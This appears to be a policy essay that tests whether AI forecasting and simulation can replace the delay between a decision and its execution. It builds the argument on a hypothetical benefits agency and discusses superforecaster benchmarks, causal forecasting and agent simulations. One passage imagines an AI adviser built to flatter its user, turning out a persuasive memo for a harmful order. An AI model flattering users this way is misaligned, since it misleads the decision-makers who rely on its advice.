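# Whether AI-Assisted Foresight Can Substitute for Time to Reflect

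## The time between an order and its execution, and the claim that AI can replace it

When a government office or a company makes a decision, time usually passes before it takes effect, while clerks draft letters, managers find staff and somebody updates the records. The *execution delay* is the time between an order and the point after which nobody can easily undo its effects. Until then, the *decision-maker*, the person or body that gave the order, can still withdraw or change it. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, can cut this delay from weeks to hours. One reply is that losing this time need not matter, because AI can also examine a plan before anyone carries it out, and so provide in minutes whatever benefit the weeks of delay did.

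In a hypothetical case, the head of a benefits agency reads a newspaper exposé one morning about fraud among the agency's claimants. Furious, the head orders the agency to stop payments to 40,000 people whom a rule has flagged. The rule flags anyone whose wages in any calendar month exceeded the monthly wage they had declared. Staff would need eleven weeks to open each file, enter the stop and send a letter, but AI agents finish the work by that evening.

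The agents do nothing wrong here. They provide *faithful execution*, which means they carry out the order as the head meant it, without resisting, reinterpreting or postponing it. The problem in the benefits agency, if there is any, is that the system does what the head asked before the head has had time to regret it. A good deal of worry about AI instead concerns systems that do something other than what people asked. Human staff rarely carry out orders this faithfully. They would spend some of their eleven weeks on the work itself, but some of the delay would probably come from a caseworker who dislikes the order and puts off the files.

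The agency is fictional, but AI agents are already taking on government work such as benefits claims, permits and document validation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026). Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the US states of Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in technology that uses AI to flag possible problems in food-assistance cases. The programme's national payment error rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025, which counts both underpayments and overpayments, and the errors are largely unintentional. A rule that flags mismatches in such records will therefore catch many people who have not committed fraud.

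Executing orders this quickly also does not require very capable AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by the AI evaluator METR, reports that an agent built on GPT-5, added in August 2025, succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also written for METR, described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. Stopping a payment is a far smaller task than any of these. METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many copies of an agent can work on them in parallel. The agency needs many copies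 of an agent that can do a few minutes' clerical work. Judging whether the order is wise is harder to divide among copies, and METR warns that its test tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Agents fast enough to remove the delay could well arrive before agents good enough to review the plan.

### What the eleven weeks could do

The clerical work took eleven weeks. Nobody had set that time aside for reflection, but five other things could happen during it without taking extra time. These can be called the jobs of delay.

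1. Errors in the plan come to light. A claimant who earns wages every four weeks gets thirteen pay packets a year, so one calendar month contains two of them, and the rule flags that claimant for a month of double pay. A caseworker might spot the pattern by Wednesday.
2. Affected people object. Claimants who have had the letter ring up, appeal, or go to their elected representative, and the agency has to answer them.
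3. Anger fades. The head was angry at the fraudsters on Monday, and perhaps angrier at looking foolish in print. By the third week the story has left the front page.
4. Evidence arrives. The newspaper corrects a figure, or investigators finish checking the first few hundred stopped claims and can say how many were fraudulent.
5. The decision-maker thinks again. With no new facts at all, the head may come to doubt that an agency should cut off a family's income first and check afterwards.

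Some of these look alike but are different. Anyone could have found the double-pay error in the records on Monday, but the investigators' results did not exist yet. Calming down is also different from thinking again, since a person can calm down and still stick to a bad plan, or see that it is bad while still angry.

Much of the benefit of slow execution came from its being gradual. Over eleven weeks, or 55 working days, the staff would stop roughly 730 payments a day. After the first week, about 3,600 claimants would have lost their payments and more than 36,000 would not, so the agency could still apply whatever it had learned from the first group to everyone else. When the agents finish by evening, every claimant has lost their payments before the agency can apply what it learns. The agency can restore the payments and send the arrears, but it cannot so easily restore a tenancy that someone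 lost in the meantime.

The weeks guaranteed none of this. Caseworkers miss patterns, claimants leave letters unopened, and some people are as angry in June as they were in April. Delay also costs money, because every real fraudster on the list collects for up to eleven more weeks, and that loss can exceed what the agency would gain by waiting. A replacement therefore only has to do about as well as a haphazard process that nobody designed.

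### The substitution claim

*AI foresight* is the use of AI to forecast, simulate and red-team a plan before anyone carries it out. Red-teaming means assigning a person or an AI to find the ways the plan will fail. In the benefits agency, before the agents open any files, other AI systems might spend twenty minutes running the rule against past records, estimating how many of the flagged people will appeal, playing the part of claimants who receive the letter, and arguing against the order as hard as they can. The head would have their report by one o'clock.

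The *substitution claim* is that AI foresight can do what execution delay did, so losing the delay does no harm. It depends on four premises.

| Premise | What would make it false in the benefits case | Sections that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delay was valuable only for the five jobs. | The weeks had some further worth, for instance because the agency owed claimants notice whatever they would have done with it. | What an objection does when a person makes it; What AI foresight can replace and what it cannot |
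| 2. Each job consists in producing information or a better judgement. | An appeal matters because it can force the agency to stop, and not only because of what the agency learns from it. | What an objection does when a person makes it; Calming down before deciding; Changing one's own mind by reflection |
| 3. AI can produce that information or judgement before execution. | The forecasts are poor, the simulated claimants behave unlike the real ones, or the decisive fact does not exist on Monday. | Forecasting what a plan will lead to; Simulating a plan and searching it for flaws; Predicting what affected people will object to; Evidence that only arrives with time |
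| 4. The decision-maker will use what the AI produces. | The head never asks for the report, or skims it and goes ahead. | Whether a decision-maker consults the analysis and heeds it |

If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows. Because the claim is that the agency loses *nothing* by giving up the delay, it is also easy to refute. One job that AI foresight cannot do is enough, unless foresight does the others so much better that the agency is better off overall. This weaker claim, that AI foresight more than makes up for the loss, is more interesting to defend, and it requires judging how much each job was worth.

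The argument depends on the second premise more than it seems to. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in effect defends that premise. Qureshi argues that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding the situation, failing to see the consequences, or failing to find a less harmful solution, rather than from a wish to do harm, and that AI tools could help with all of these. If that is right, better information would solve most of the problem. But Qureshi also observes that people sometimes know there is a problem and still do too little about it. A head of agency who half suspects that the rule is crude, and signs anyway because the newspaper is on the desk, would be in roughly that position, and a better forecast would confirm what they already half know.

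Running more copies of an AI model shortens some kinds of work, such as checking 40,000 files against payroll records or drafting the ten best arguments against the order. More computation does not speed up other processes, whether in the world or in a person. A landlord cannot send a late-rent notice before the rent is due, a tribunal hears an appeal on the day it sits, and a furious person takes hours or days to calm down.

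A process like this can correct an order only if it finishes before the order is executed. Eleven weeks is 77 days, long enough for letters to arrive, for a rent payment to be missed and for many people to change their minds. If the agents take eight hours, the delay is about 230 times shorter, and anything that takes longer than a working day comes too late to correct the order. AI cannot make the landlord or the tribunal move faster, but it can predict what they would have done. Whether the prediction is as good as the event will vary from job to job.

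### Technology that speeds up and people who do not

The same mismatch appears on a much larger scale in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. The paper considers a period in which AI takes over much of the labour of research and a century of technological progress happens in under a decade. To illustrate this, it compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

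The danger MacAskill and Moorhouse describe comes from unequal acceleration. If everything sped up tenfold, including people's thinking, history would unfold the same way, only sooner. They also imagine technology changing as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, over the same hundred years, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it, so a serious blunder would be more likely. They expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science, where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot, more than drug development or particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Good decisions would still have to wait for people to think and for institutions to follow their own schedules.

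They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, as evidence that the time matters. Kennedy wrote that if the group had been obliged to decide within twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He was well placed to judge, but this is still a guess about something that did not happen. It also concerns time to deliberate before a decision, while the eleven weeks at the benefits agency come after one. In the compressed crisis, the President has to act quickly. The head of the agency does not, and could tell the agents to hold off until Friday. But someone now has to choose that pause while angry, whereas under the old arrangement it came whether anyone chose it or not.

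MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to forecast better than the best human forecasters, and they suggest that a good record on questions with checkable answers could give people reason to trust these systems on questions without such answers. AI social scientists might foresee a policy's effects and prevent disastrous miscalculations, and AI advisers might identify policies that a government should reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse even think AI could match or surpass people at ethical reasoning. One experiment they cite found that brief conversations with the model GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This is some evidence that people can change their minds within minutes, though reconsidering a conspiracy theory is different from reconsidering an order given that morning.

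MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems, such as searching by hand for new drugs, can be left to safe and very capable AI, but they reject the general claim that making AI safe is the only preparation needed. Some challenges will arrive before the AI that could manage them. Some remedies take years however good the advice is, because people have to negotiate a treaty or build an institution, and because leaders' beliefs may not adapt fast enough.

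Other chances disappear once people know more. The United States and China could agree today that whichever of them first builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will share the benefits, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign, and better analysis at that point cannot bring the bargain back. Similarly, officials at a benefits agency would probably find it easier to agree that claimants get a hearing before their payments are stopped if they decide this before there is a list of 40,000 names or a headline.

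The obstacle most relevant to the substitution claim is that leaders may not want the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. An AI adviser could be built to disagree with its user or to flatter them. By one o'clock, a flattering one would have given the head of the agency a well-argued memo in favour of stopping the payments.

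The paper therefore recommends both building AI tools for forecasting and policy advice and slowing the intelligence explosion, so that decision-makers and institutions have more time to react thoughtfully. Qureshi also sees a role for slowing dangerous technologies alongside faster work on decision tools, but notes that a developer can start on a tool without anyone's agreement, while a slowdown needs the consent of officials or companies. None of these writers claims that AI can fully replace time to reflect. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's arguments for stretching out the intelligence explosion is that time makes AI advice more useful, because people would have longer to benefit from it before the hardest decisions arrive.

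## Forecasting what a plan will lead to

Before the agents stop any payments, the head of the benefits agency would want to know roughly how many claimants will appeal, how many will win, and how many will fall behind on their rent. Over eleven weeks the agency would find out by watching, whereas AI has to estimate the numbers beforehand.

Few people are good at forecasting what a plan will lead to. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected checkable political and economic predictions from experts and found that they did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group who did much better. AI forecasts are now usually compared with those of these *superforecasters*, people who have a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts.

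### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through several stages of research. The stages are much the same from company to company, though the details differ.

A forecast can be checked only if somebody first makes the question precise. "Will stopping the payments cause hardship?" is too vague, but it could be replaced with "Will tribunals have overturned at least 4,000 of the 40,000 stops by 31 December?" Such questions are hard to write. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, points out that the forecasting site Metaculus annuls roughly 8 per cent of its questions for ambiguity or other problems, even though professionals curate them. A precise question can also be the wrong one. If most of the wrongly stopped claimants never appeal, the number of overturned stops will look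 reassuring whatever happens to those claimants.

The next step is to find a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For the agency, this might be the share of stops that tribunals overturned after earlier fraud drives. The standard prompt Metaculus uses for its own test bots illustrates the reasoning. The model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come true. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

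The system then searches for current information that might justify moving away from the base rate. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a skilled forecaster a week. For one question, an agent from the company Preseen read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's PDFs.

Finally, the system makes several forecasts and combines them, because separate attempts contain different errors, some of which cancel out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes a minimal version from the AI company xAI, which gave its model search tools, had it make eight forecasts and averaged them. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) outlines a longer pipeline from Cassi AI. It breaks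 the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves material and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final number.

More forecasts are not always better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a Metaculus tournament in summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots did far worse than a team of the ten best.

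Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes one forecast in detail. Some philanthropists had begun a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely the US rate was to halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five, it gave a probability of 7 per cent, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project's own schedule left little room for trials and approval, that people may not bother with a daily nasal spray to avoid a mild illness, and that the US does not routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to show that the rate had halved.

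Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how one reads the ambiguous wording. The agreement is encouraging, but three forecasters who have read much the same evidence can make the same mistake, and nobody will know the outcome until 2040.

Forethought, which also published the paper on the intelligence explosion, wants forecasting to become as easy as a web search. Its *Design sketches* (2026) calls this *ambient superforecasting*. The user types an ordinary question, and the system turns it into several precise ones, estimates the probabilities and explains how its answers might differ from what the user had in mind. It might also warn the user when its record on that kind of question is weak. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.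 An agency that can carry out an order in eight hours cannot wait that long, but it could run dozens of five-minute AI forecasts in a morning.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that tribunals will overturn at least 4,000 stops by the end of the year. Anna says 80 per cent and Ben says 60 per cent. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the tribunals overturn that many, Anna scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, so Anna wins. If they overturn fewer, Anna scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.36, so Ben wins.

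A single question is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, so researchers average the score over many. Someone who always answers 50 per cent will average 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 90 per cent can expect 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, converts these scores to an index on which always saying 50 per cent earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters score 68.9. Harford explains that a forecaster would get the same score by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to each event that happened and a 31.1 per cent chance to each that did not. This is much better than guessing, but a head of agency who thinks superforecasters know the future should probably expect less of them.

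### AI against the best human forecasters

The institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from data series such as stock prices or counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers the market questions in some ways the better test of judgement, because many concern one-off events with no data series to look up.

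In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked first among the AI entries, and on market questions it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute's tests could not rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they call a difference real. The 95 per cent confidence intervals also overlap a lot, though failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than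 with AI being ahead.

The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. The institute adjusts for each set's difficulty but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In mid-October, Harford put the best specialised AI forecasters at 68.8, a tenth of a point below the superforecasters, with ordinary people at 62.8 and untuned language models just over 61. The institute was still gathering the new human forecasts at that time.

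Metaculus has more recent data on human forecasters. It pays ten professionals, chosen for their forecasting records on the site, to answer some of the same questions as AI bots at about the same time. It then compares the team of professionals with a team of the ten best bots.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
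| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened, so zero is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did on a typical question. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of 1 per cent, which Wilson could not distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but the professionals in the spring round had three days for each question, while Metaculus gave the bots an hour and a half.

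People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. In spring 2026, two people came first and second and Preseen's bot came third. De Neufville reported that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. The autumn Cup will end on 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026). Each season has only about fifty questions, so the order near the top depends heavily on luck.

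### Are the systems just copying the market?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters to governments and businesses, disputes the claim of parity. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but several of its points are good, and other people have checked some of them.

The most serious problem is copying. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market price from ten days before their answer is due. Since markets are fairly accurate, a system could score well with no skill of its own by submitting that price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

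Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who only copied the market price would score 70.93 on the market questions. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than that, and Cassi 5.67 higher. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, so most would have done better by copying it. No entry clearly beat the price once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote that the market's 36 per cent seemed about right.

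This makes it unlikely that Cassi is merely copying the market, but it does not show how much information Cassi's system adds to the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, found that leading language models added close to nothing, and that larger models did no better. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but only one round of human forecasts was available. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market trackers.

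This dispute matters more to the benefits agency than the exact ranking, because nobody runs a prediction market on whether 40,000 claimants will fall behind on their rent. Dominus reports that the institute's baseline models score 68.1 on market questions when they can see the price and 51.5 when they cannot, which is barely better than answering 50 per cent every time. Those models lack the search and other tools that a system like Cassi's has, so they are a poor guide to what the best AI can do without market prices. The Metaculus tournament is better evidence because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, although they may have found public prices for some of the same events.

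Good Judgment also objects that the resolved questions lean towards short horizons. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but the distant ones have no answers yet, and Metaculus's tournament questions all resolve within months. This objection is weaker in the benefits case than it would be for a treaty or a pension reform. Predicting most of what the agency would have learned during its eleven weeks means forecasting eleven weeks ahead at most, which is well within the range these tests cover. The objection still applies to forecasts of how the episode will affect public trust in the agency over the next decade.

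Another complaint is that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone, under time pressure, on many questions, whereas Good Judgment typically assigns 16 or more to each question and lets them update their forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd is unfair. The Metaculus professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, and the best bots have matched them anyway. In July Good Judgment was still saying that the professionals had beaten the bots in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was true until mid-2025, but by spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points.

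Almost everyone in this argument has a stake in it. De Neufville works with Preseen, and Vaticinus is also a forecasting business. But the Metaculus results include fresh human forecasts on the same questions, and they agree with ForecastBench. On short-term questions about public events, the best AI systems therefore seem to be about as good as the best people.

### Is there much room above the best people?

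Some researchers expect AI forecasters to stop improving at about this level. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argue that so much of politics depends on chance that even an ideal forecaster would make many errors. They call this irreducible error and think trained people are already close to the limit it sets. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

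Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a similar argument from Daniel Reeves, that even motivated traders may find little left to predict beyond what a crude formula captures. Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make their matches hard to predict, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. In the sports study, the markets improved on guessing 50 per cent by about 0.04 Brier points. The professionals on Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, improve on it by about 0.13, so those questions leave far more to predict than the sports results would suggest.

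Alexander then roughly estimates how much room for improvement is left, assuming that AI's gain over top forecasters will match earlier gains in prediction or chess. If a market of strong forecasters gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent, depending on the comparison used. Alexander thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will forecast much better than the best people, but concedes that these are very simple calculations.

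The evidence since then does not settle the question. Bots caught up with the professionals in about a year, then moved by only one point between spring and summer 2026, a change Wilson found was well within the range of chance. A plateau would look like this, but so might a single season of steady progress in such noisy data. Nothing so far contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, though they could be proved wrong within a year.

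A plateau in forecasting accuracy would be a problem for the claim that AI foresight can substitute for time, largely regardless of who wins forecasting tournaments. Waiting can resolve uncertainty that even the best forecast leaves. If the best possible forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of a surge in successful appeals, an agency that waits will eventually know whether the surge happened.

### What happens if we do this?

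Almost all of these results concern whether something will happen, but the head of the agency needs to compare what will happen if the payments stop with what will happen if they continue. De Neufville similarly notes that decision-makers seldom know what to do with a single probability, because they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less likely.

A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that some condition holds. Until recently, AI was bad at these. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but still rated AI below the top superforecasters on this kind of question. They were working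 on a new test that should give a better measure in a few months.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead, because the condition may be a sign of whatever causes the outcome rather than the cause itself. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 US elections. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helps them win and then persists into 2027. Someone deciding how to vote needs a *causal* forecast, which estimates what the victory itself would change.

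The same thing can happen at the benefits agency, in a way that makes a bad order look safe. Suppose nobody has checked whether the rule for flagging claimants is sound or crude. If it is sound, most of the people it flags have undeclared wages and can manage without the benefit for a while. If it is crude, many of them cannot. Suppose too that most agencies check a rule like this before they act, and so usually go ahead only when it is sound. The question is whether more than 5,000 of the claimants will be behind with their rent by the end of June. These figures are invented:

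| | Rule is sound | Rule is crude |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, before anyone checks | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a typical agency goes ahead | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of more than 5,000 in arrears if payments stop | 10% | 70% |
| Chance of more than 5,000 in arrears if payments continue | 10% | 10% |

The conditional forecast is the probability of these arrears *if an agency stops the payments*. Four out of five agencies that stop them have a sound rule, so the probability is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%. But this head is acting because of a newspaper article and would sign the order whether the rule was sound or crude, so the order is no evidence that anyone checked the rule. The correct probability for this head is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%. If the payments continue, the probability is 10%. Stopping them therefore adds 30 percentage points of risk, rather than the 12 implied by the conditional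 forecast.

A forecaster could make this mistake and still have a good track record. Among all the agencies that stop payments, the arrears occur 22 per cent of the time. A forecaster who says 22 per cent in every such case will average a Brier score of about 0.172, and one who says 40 per cent will average 0.204, which is worse. The first forecaster would rank higher in the tournament, even though the second gave the number this head needs.

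Nobody can score the forecast for the option the head rejects. If the payments stop, nobody will learn how many claimants would have fallen behind had the payments continued, so nobody can check the 10 per cent. If they continue, nobody can check the forecast for stopping them. A record of conditional forecasts therefore covers only the options people chose, and because they had reasons for choosing them, those options are not a random sample.

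The simplest way to reduce the problem is to tell the forecaster why the head is giving the order. Alexander reports a more general suggestion from people at the institute: add more variables to the forecast and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for AI. At least one company already does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method helps only if the important variable is on the list. A forecaster who did not consider the quality of the rule would still say 22 per cent.

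The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to test causal forecasts directly. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This should show whether AI systems can tell the three kinds of question apart, although a game follows rules that someone wrote down. The agency cannot go back to Monday morning and decide differently. It could stop a few hundred payments chosen at random and compare those claimants with the rest, but it would have to wait until their rent was due to see the effects.

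### Rare, distant and unprecedented outcomes

The outcomes that would most trouble the agency may be unlikely, such as a suicide that leads to a public inquiry, or a court ruling that the whole scheme was unlawful. Brier scores are a poor way to find out who can forecast these. If a certain kind of disaster has a 1 in 100 chance, a forecaster who correctly says 1 per cent will average a score of 0.0099, and one who always says it is impossible will average 0.0100. Detecting that difference would take a very large number of questions, yet the second forecaster would tell the head to ignore a risk that would produce, on average, one disaster in every 100 such orders.

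Hardly any long-run forecasts have come due, so their accuracy is hard to check. When Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, they put its chances at 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, admitted on Astral Codex Ten to being briefly shaken before deciding that the question was outside the range in which these systems are reliable. That may well be right, but anyone would like to believe it about an unwelcome forecast, and an agency head who wants to go ahead with a plan could say it just as easily.

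There is some evidence that good forecasters struggle with unprecedented change. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about a million resolved forecasts from four platforms, which generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters have particularly struggled with AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace the most. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did.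 One such miss proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance do happen, but a long run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to luck. Base rates may be part of the cause, because they assume that the future will resemble past cases. Forethought acknowledges that base rates help least with some of the questions that matter most, and that current models often fail to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar.

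An AI forecaster could find plenty of earlier cases of stopping benefits, but fewer of stopping them for 40,000 people in one afternoon. In the earlier cases, staff usually worked through the files over weeks. A base rate from those cases would include the advantage of that delay, so it would probably make the order look safer than it is.

Forecasters also answer only the questions they are asked. Good Judgment found in its trials that AI often wrote poor forecasting questions, for instance by assuming data that did not exist or missing the political context. It says no benchmark measures how well AI writes them. The head of the agency might ask how many claimants will appeal and get an excellent estimate. But the order is bad mainly because of the double-pay error, and nobody would ask for a forecast about that unless they already suspected it.

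## Simulating a plan and searching it for flaws

The benefits agency could look for problems that nobody suspects, such as the double-pay error, by acting the plan out beforehand or by having a person or an AI attack it.

### How a simulation runs

In an *LLM agent simulation*, large language models (LLMs) play the people or organisations that a plan would affect. Forethought has sketched a version it calls "scenario planning on tap". Scenario planning normally takes workshops and a lot of expert time, but this version is meant to let anyone run it from a typed description.

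The head of the benefits agency would describe the order, and the system would request any missing details, such as whether the letter gives a reason for the stop. The head could settle each detail or have the system vary it. The system would then choose the main actors, perhaps claimants, landlords, call-centre staff, a tribunal and the newspaper, and research each of them. On the first simulated day, each model receives the information its character would have and chooses what the character does. One claimant rings the agency, another never opens the letter, and a landlord does nothing yet. A separate model, the "game master", determines the results of these decisions, such as how long the phone queue gets. The actors then respond to the new situation, and the cycle continues until the eleventh week. The system repeats the whole simulation hundreds of times.

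Finally, the system compares the runs to find where they diverge. Suppose rent arrears stay low in 300 of 500 runs and soar in the other 200, and in nearly all the bad runs the phone lines jammed within three days. The head would then know to worry about the phones, and could not have learned that from a single probability of arrears. But the 200 bad runs do not mean there is a 40 per cent chance of serious arrears, because that share depends on the game master's assumptions about phone queues and landlords. If it wrongly assumes that tribunals hear appeals within a week, they will do so in all 500 runs, and another 5,000 runs would not correct the mistake.

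Forethought acknowledges this weakness and warns that a systematic bias in the game master would distort everything that follows. It also expects simulations to improve less predictably than forecasts, because feedback is slower and noisier. Developers can replay historical episodes, check that the runs are consistent, or ask experts whether the runs seem realistic. These checks can't fully establish whether a simulation has captured how the world works or only produced coherent stories. Forethought still thinks an unvalidated tool could be useful if it makes people consider possibilities they would otherwise miss.

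### Thirteen thousand simulated graduation guests

One organisation has already changed what it does because of such a simulation. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, describe 16 months of work with a university's emergency-preparedness team. Their first prototype simulated 100 students reading a lockdown announcement and passing on garbled versions of it online. The team cared about misinformation but did not trust the result, because much of the real conversation in an emergency happens in private channels and nobody could compare it with the simulation.

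They switched to evacuating the annual graduation ceremony, which anyone can watch. The simulation grew from 500 agents to 3,000 and then to about 13,000, as many as attend the real event. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided what each agent would do and wrote its messages, while rule-based code moved the agents around a model of the stadium. In the 3,000-agent version, crowds jammed well before they reached the exits, because students headed for distant exits and collided on the way. The team used recordings of these jams to train the volunteers who direct the crowd.

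These early versions left out the students' families, who make up more than half of those attending. Nobody had mentioned families in the planning interviews, but one of the team's specialists brought them up after watching a simulation. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the worst congestion formed near the family seating, as students went to find their relatives. After the researchers added families, the simulated crowd took about 20 minutes to leave, as the real one does.

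The team was then willing to simulate emergencies. Its first idea, moving the volunteers, made little difference. In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit in the north-western corner let 80 per cent of the crowd get out in 23 per cent less time. A team member suggested a gate behind the stage, but it helped less in the simulation, and the team dropped the idea. The team adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency, and submitted the north-western exit for a formal feasibility review.

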